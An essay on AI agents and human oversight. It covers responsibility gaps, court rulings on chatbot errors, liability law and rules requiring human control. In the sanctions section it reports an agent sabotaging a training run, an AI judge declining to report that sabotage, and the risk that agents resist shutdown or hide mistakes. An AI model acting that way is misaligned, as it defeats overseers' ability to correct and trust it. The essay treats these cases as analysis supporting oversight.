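Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because people's ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with it. Peter Königs asks why a gap would be a problem even if it existed, which is a good question about ordinary accidents. If the storage company has taken every reasonable precaution, its client is insured and engineers fix the fault, it isn't obvious what anybody would gain from finding someone to blame.

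A gap in responsibility matters more if people can create it on purpose. A manager who expects that nobody will be blamed for an agent's decisions has a reason to give it the decisions most likely to cause trouble. The threat of blame would then be gone for the decisions where it was useful. This concern doesn't apply if the manager remains responsible for delegating, but that requires other people to examine the manager's choice to delegate, and not just the agent's actions, when something goes wrong.

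John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may even be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs or harms someone, and the person who decides has to live with it. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients might feel guilty for years, even after choosing well. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that guilt, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame for the outcome.

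Relief from guilt is a real benefit, but Danaher's argument applies to fewer decisions than it may seem to. The hospital still has to choose a machine and the principles it follows, and patients can reasonably ask who chose them and why. Some apparently tragic choices result from earlier decisions, such as buying too few ventilators. A machine that made the bedside choice painless could reduce the pressure to correct those decisions.

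### The moral crumple zone

A person can also receive too much blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Uber reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family soon after the fatal crash in Tempe. In 2019, prosecutors announced that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted the test car's operator for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

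Elish's term only partly fits this case. The operator could probably have prevented or softened the crash by watching the road, so she had enough control to deserve some blame. But Uber had removed or neglected several other safeguards and given her a job that people do badly. She was the only person a court punished, though prosecutors may have had sound legal reasons for treating Uber differently, since it's often hard to prove that a company committed a crime.

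Permission requests could put many more people in that position. If the storage agent asks to delete 60 folders and the administrator approves them all, the log records a human decision each time, even if the requests never mentioned an auditor. The company or the agent's developer can then cite those approvals as evidence that the administrator was responsible. In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so approval is poor evidence of an informed choice. It would be fairer to ask whether the reviewer had the time and information to refuse, and who decided how many requests they would receive.

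Sparrow anticipated this problem in his dilemma about the commander. An army can always name an officer to blame, but it may then punish that officer for something they couldn't control. Closing a responsibility gap by decree is therefore safer for liability than for blame, because insurance can cover the damages a company owes but not a prison sentence.

### Why sanctions work differently on an agent

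The prospect of blame and punishment also influences behaviour. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that this is one reason people can delegate to each other, and that it doesn't apply to AI agents.

An AI agent can make a decision without bearing its consequences, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls "accountability asymmetry". Suppose a physics simulation keeps failing. A scientist or an AI agent could make it finish by accepting larger numerical errors or switching off a check that reveals a physical mistake. The scientist knows that colleagues may find out and that their career could suffer. The agent may also predict that the shortcut will hide a mistake, but it has no career to protect. The laboratory can retrain or restrict the agent afterwards, but the laboratory and its staff bear the consequences.

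Training can discourage an agent from taking shortcuts, and DeBardeleben considers such training essential. But fear of losing a job can deter an employee from any misconduct the employer might discover, including kinds nobody has thought of. Training sometimes fails to generalise to those unforeseen cases. The threat of a lawsuit affects the company, and it changes what the agent does only if the company responds beforehand, for instance by narrowing the agent's permissions.

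DeBardeleben offers an argument but doesn't measure how much of people's good conduct depends on sanctions. Sanctions would have done little to change how Knight Capital's technicians acted, because they were trying to stop the losses and didn't understand the fault. The Tempe operator looked at her phone even though she risked losing her job and going to prison. Sanctions help most when somebody recognises a harmful shortcut and is tempted to take it, so the asymmetry should matter most then.

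DeBardeleben warns of a risk in one obvious response, which is to give AI agents something to lose. An agent that cared about its own future might resist being switched off or hide its mistakes to keep its authority. Employees hide mistakes for similar reasons, but they usually can't do it as fast as software can.

He proposes instead that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. The reviewer also needs to differ from the agent in a way that affects its judgment. In a simulation that Anthropic ran, an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

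### How courts have treated AI's mistakes

Long before AI, courts had rules for people who act through others. In many legal systems, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A company is also generally bound by contracts its representative makes if it authorized the representative to make them, or led the other side to believe it had. These rules hold whoever benefits from delegating responsible, even if they didn't control each act.

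The rules that make an employer liable for an employee's wrongs don't transfer neatly to AI agents, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong. Courts have so far tended to avoid this difficulty by treating an AI system's output as the company's own.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that explained this policy.

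Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of its website. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

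The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also gave no reasons for its argument, so the tribunal didn't have to answer a well-supported version of it.

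Later rulings have gone the same way. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defences that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly.

A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) had ruled on the cancellation of federal humanities grants. A member of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The grants ChatGPT marked as related included one for an anthology of fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers. When the grantees sued, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination by viewpoint. The judge answered that the government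 and ChatGPT were not distinct actors under the Constitution and that the government couldn't escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT", the Miami Herald reported. She found no evidence that staff had meaningfully reviewed the reasons ChatGPT gave.

The head of the agency that awarded the grants testified that he had made the final decision, but the judge found him powerless because DOGE's staff had overruled his objections and used his signature on decisions they had already made. A court that examined an agent's permission requests as closely could find that the reviewer's approval was also only a formality.

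None of these systems was fully an agent, because they only produced text and people or ordinary software did the rest. The rulings show that judges are reluctant to accept blaming the machine as an excuse, but they don't settle who is responsible when an agent chooses a harmful means that its user neither requested nor expected.

### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to civil lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

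The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was pending, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. It cited Moffatt as an attempt, which is slightly misleading because the words "separate legal entity" were the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's position. The law therefore bars a defence that hardly anyone had tried, before companies could develop a better version.

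Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text still allows defendants to raise other defences, including evidence on causation and on whether the harm was foreseeable, and to argue that somebody else was partly at fault. Plaintiffs must still prove their case.

Suppose the deleted invoices belonged to a client, who sues the storage company in California. Under AB 316, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that it took ordinary care, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the developer shares the fault. The company can therefore still make much of Matthias's argument about control and foresight through these defenses, and a client who can't show that anybody was careless may lose.

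### When everyone was careful

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm others. A common economic test of negligence, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, shows the difficulty. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

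$$B < pL$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. This version assumes the precaution would remove the risk completely. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the agent destroys client records worth $100,000, so the expected loss is $2,000. If a review costing $1,500 a year would prevent this, the company is negligent if it skips the review and has to pay for the loss. If the review costs $5,000, skipping it is reasonable and the client bears the loss.

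Under strict liability, the company would pay in both cases. It would still skip the $5,000 review, because paying $2,000 a year on average is cheaper. But it would have to count that $2,000 as a cost of using the agent. If the agent saved only $1,000 a year, the company would do better to stop using it. Strict liability can therefore discourage delegation that isn't worth its risks, even when no precaution is worth its cost.

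*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes proposals of both kinds in Congress. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Trahan's rule would suit a case like the Medicare breach, where the developer also ran the agent. It fits the storage company's case less well, because the developer knows nothing about the auditor and the company could easily have warned the agent.

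Criminal law is harder to adapt. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and an agent may break into a system without anyone having intended it. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. A legislature could punish people who recklessly release a dangerous agent, but the offence would then be the decision to release it, and prosecutors would need evidence of what those people knew at the time.

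## Laws that require human control

Liability law determines who pays after an agent has done harm, but a few other rules require human control beforehand. Some give a person a say in an individual decision, such as whether a bank refuses a loan. Others require someone to approve a whole system, but not each of its actions. Few apply to the storage company, because legislators have concentrated on machines that make decisions about people, drive cars or fire weapons.

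### A person in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The organisation that decides why and how to use their data must respect this right.

Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender might therefore let software refuse a loan, but an employee must review the case if the applicant asks, which helps only applicants who know they can ask.

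Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an organization cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the agency's automated credit score was itself a decision if lenders drew strongly on it, even though the lenders had formal authority over each loan.

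### Oversight as part of the design

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places its main duty on a system's provider, usually the developer. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this work must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

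- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the customer to take. Under Article 26, the customer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

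These requirements apply to the system as a whole, so somebody must be able to step in at any time, but nobody has to examine each case. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration and border work if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match there could get the wrong person detained.

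The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, so no provider has to comply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that tidies a company's storage almost certainly wouldn't be.

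### Approving a weapon or a car

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is a policy that binds the US military, but the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, so a drone that steers itself towards a tank the operator chose is semi-autonomous.

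Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgment by deciding to send the weapon, where and for how long, without approving each shot. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commanders intended, it must stop or request an operator's input. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

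The directive exempts some supervised weapons from this senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable, since such weapons have existed for decades and a crew may have only seconds to respond. But supervision is also weakest during such attacks, and the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft thought they were defending against one.

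The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies least on human supervision. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" only if nobody is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a watchful driver, as Uber's test car in Tempe did, is therefore not legally self-driving, and the person at the wheel keeps a driver's duties.

Once a car passes the test, a company becomes responsible for how it drives. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A person who sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself can't be convicted of an offence that results from its driving, such as speeding. They must stay fit to drive and take over when the car alerts them, and their immunity ends once they have had enough time to do so. If the car needs nobody in that seat, a licensed operator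 oversees the journey. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it misleads them about safety. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary, but is the only one of these rules written for software agents like the storage company's. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can access and do, name the people who are accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do.

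The framework recommends requiring human approval only before certain kinds of action. These include irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, high-stakes ones, such as changing sensitive records, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. It also warns about automation bias and tells organisations to check regularly whether their human oversight works. An administrator at the storage company would have received a request before the invoices were permanently deleted, but might still have approved it.

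| Rule | Who has the duty | What a person controls | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation using personal data | A single decision, often only on request | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the provider | The system, with the power to override any case | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US military | The weapon's design and each decision to use it | Binding as internal policy |
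| Automated Vehicles Act | The company behind the car, or a licensed operator | The system | Passed, full scheme planned for 2027 |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that use agents | The system, and selected actions | Voluntary |

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty yet requires human control of autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

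States have agreed on more of the substance than the deadlock suggests. The *Rolling text* (2025), provisional wording from the convention's expert group (the GGE on LAWS), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in these tasks. Under this wording, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning as it operates, and people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should disable itself. Almost all of this control is indirect, because commanders set limits and the weapon selects targets within them.

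When the group met again in September 2026, its chair explained the limits of the definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves, and the definition doesn't apply. It does apply if they name only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that class to attack. This distinction is close to the one between closed and open delegation. Türkiye put on record that references to control don't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

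States then had to decide at a conference in Geneva that November whether to turn this work into a treaty. Løvold (2026), a supporter of new rules, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States weakened the proposal over several days. At two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone.

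JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the instrument will be binding only after the group has finished drafting it. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

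Before the conference, Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, listed Israel among the states opposing a timetable for a binding instrument. France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called for a strict mandate, but the UK did not join them. China's position has long depended on how autonomous weapons are defined. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, such as being impossible to stop after launch. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict armies very little.

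The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asks states to go much further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of commuters by the time a weapon finds it. The 2025 text included a restriction of this kind, but it was gone from the draft by the following summer. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

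The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". It keeps the United States and Russia in the talks, but it also lets either of them block a binding text in 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this successfully by writing treaties outside this convention. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, so a separate treaty on autonomous weapons might not bind the armies that matter most.

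### The case against requiring a supervisor

Laws that require a human supervisor assume that supervisors can do the job. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies on how governments should oversee their algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they defer to bad advice and override good advice.

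His second objection is that such policies do damage even when everybody follows them. A government agency can answer doubts about a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official always has the final say, which makes the system look safe enough to adopt. The policy also creates a moral crumple zone before the system is in use, because the vendor and the agency can blame the official if the system later harms someone.

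Green proposes to move the burden from the supervisor to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all for that decision, and show with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. For example, someone would have to test whether caseworkers catch the algorithm's mistakes before their presence could count as a safeguard. The agency could then go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved its case.

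A defender of oversight rules can reply that supervisors have purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, such as treating people with dignity, explaining decisions, and slowing the process enough for others to object. A family that loses its benefits may reasonably want to speak to somebody even if that person rarely changes the result. But these purposes call for different designs, and an official who has two minutes per case can hardly serve any of them.

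The duty also gives courts something to enforce. Article 22 was an obstacle to SCHUFA's scores because it requires more than automated processing. Green's objection is strongest against laws that only require a person to be present, and much weaker against a rule that lets a judge ask what that person did. His alternative, public review, makes sense for an algorithm that decides who gets benefits, but nobody will hold a public consultation on a storage agent.

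### Article 14 and what supervisors can do

Article 14 is better than many of the policies Green criticised because it makes the developer responsible for a design that people can supervise. This fits the research, which has found that displays showing a machine's goals and reasons help people recover from its mistakes, but telling people to concentrate doesn't.

The weakest requirement is that supervisors "remain aware" of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions could prevent this bias, so a supervisor may know about it and still have it. The monitoring requirement is also hard to meet, because people can't pay close attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens.

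A stop button is useful only if a supervisor has time to press it, as the crash in Tempe showed. Article 14 doesn't specify how much time a supervisor should have to correct a problem after seeing it.

Having two people confirm a biometric match should help, but how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both confirm

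$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$$

If both reviewers see the same blurred photograph and the same confidence score, the figure could be close to 20%. Reviewing separately keeps one from copying the other, but both may still trust the machine.

The article requires "effective" oversight but doesn't specify how to measure it. A provider could supply a manual, a warning about bias and a stop button without anyone knowing whether supervisors catch errors. Planting errors would be a fairer test. If a hiring system were set to wrongly reject 50 applicants during a trial and reviewers overturned seven of those rejections, they would have done about as well as the testers in Anthropic's study. It would be hard to call that oversight effective.

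### Other ways to keep control

If people can't reliably check each action, a company or regulator can try to control something else. Each of the alternatives has its own costs and blind spots:

| Approach | What it controls | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The single case, if the reviewer understands it | A person's time for every action | Dangers the request doesn't show, and whatever a tired reviewer waves through |
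| Certifying the system | Whether it performs well enough to use | Extensive tests, repeated after changes | Conditions and tasks outside the tests |
| Autonomy certificates | How far an agent may act without its user | An outside assessor, and renewals | What the user tells the agent to do |
| Limits on actions | The worst it can do | Useful actions that the limits also block | Harm through permitted actions |
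| Staged release | How many people an early failure can reach | Delay, and close supervision at the start | Rare failures, and changes after the last stage |
| Audits | Patterns of failure over time | Good records and independent experts | The case that has already gone wrong |

Cummings argued in 2019 that the debate on weapons should shift from meaningful human control to meaningful human certification. People under fire identify targets badly, so it may be safer to prove in rigorous tests that a weapon identifies them better. The British law on cars follows much the same reasoning.

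Certification becomes expensive when failures have to be rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails in less than a share $p$ of cases, testers need the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests, $(1-p)^n$, to be at most 0.05. That requires about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tests without a single failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 tests. A carmaker can collect them, because driving consists of similar situations that recur. The developer of a general-purpose agent may not know what the next customer will ask for, and a new model or tool could make the old results irrelevant.

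Feng and colleagues suggest a certificate in which an outside body would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may run, given its model, tools and environment. Developers would have to supply evidence that this level is appropriate. Other developers and agents could then check the certificate before working with the agent. For example, a bank might refuse requests from any agent whose user only observes it. This would be useful when agents from different companies interact, which in-house approval can't address. But a certificate that requires a human approver doesn't guarantee that the approver will do the job well.

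Limits on actions work at machine speed, without anyone having to watch. Knight's $2 million limit would have worked this way if it had been connected. Such limits suit harms that someone can describe in advance, such as spending too much or touching the backups. They wouldn't have protected the invoices, because nobody had thought to list them.

Staged release, as in Utah's prescription pilot, limits the number of early mistakes while people learn how a system behaves. It works best if the system stays the same from one stage to the next. If a developer replaces the model after the first 500 patients, the evidence from those patients is about a different product.

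An audit can be cheap and still reveal a bad system. Take the agent that deletes 2,000 folders a year, 20 of them by mistake. An auditor who examines a random 5% of deletions has a chance of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

of finding at least one mistake, and a better chance if the sample is larger. That may be enough to get the agent's instructions changed. But on average the auditor finds only one of the 20 folders, and can restore even that one only if a copy exists.

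### One case or the whole system

Regulators can require a person to approve each step, which keeps individual cases under human control but gives up much of the benefit of delegating. Requiring approval only of the system as a whole keeps that benefit, but then no person decides individual cases.

Suppose the storage company's administrator spends five minutes on each of the 2,000 deletions, at $30 an hour. The reviews take 167 hours and cost $5,000, which is everything the agent saves in a year. If the administrator spends ten seconds on each instead, the reviews cost less than $170, but the approvals mean very little. The company could also test the agent thoroughly once and let it run. It could then know and accept that the agent makes about 20 mistakes a year, without anyone having decided that these invoices should be deleted.

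Some individual decisions matter enough to justify human review. Someone who might lose their liberty or benefits has a claim to a person's attention, even if an automated system performs well on average. This is the best reason for Article 22 of the GDPR. In most driving, average performance matters more, and a passenger gains nothing from being asked to approve each turn.

Singapore's checkpoints are a sensible compromise for the decisions in between. If the agent asks about only 100 of the 2,000 deletions, the administrator can spend five minutes on each, which costs $250 a year. The difficulty is choosing the 100. A rule that covers everything from the accounts department would include the invoices, but somebody has to think of accounts first. If the agent chooses, it may not realise that it should ask about the folder. The company can partly make up for this by keeping all deleted files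 for 90 days, so it could still restore the invoices if the auditor called after six weeks.
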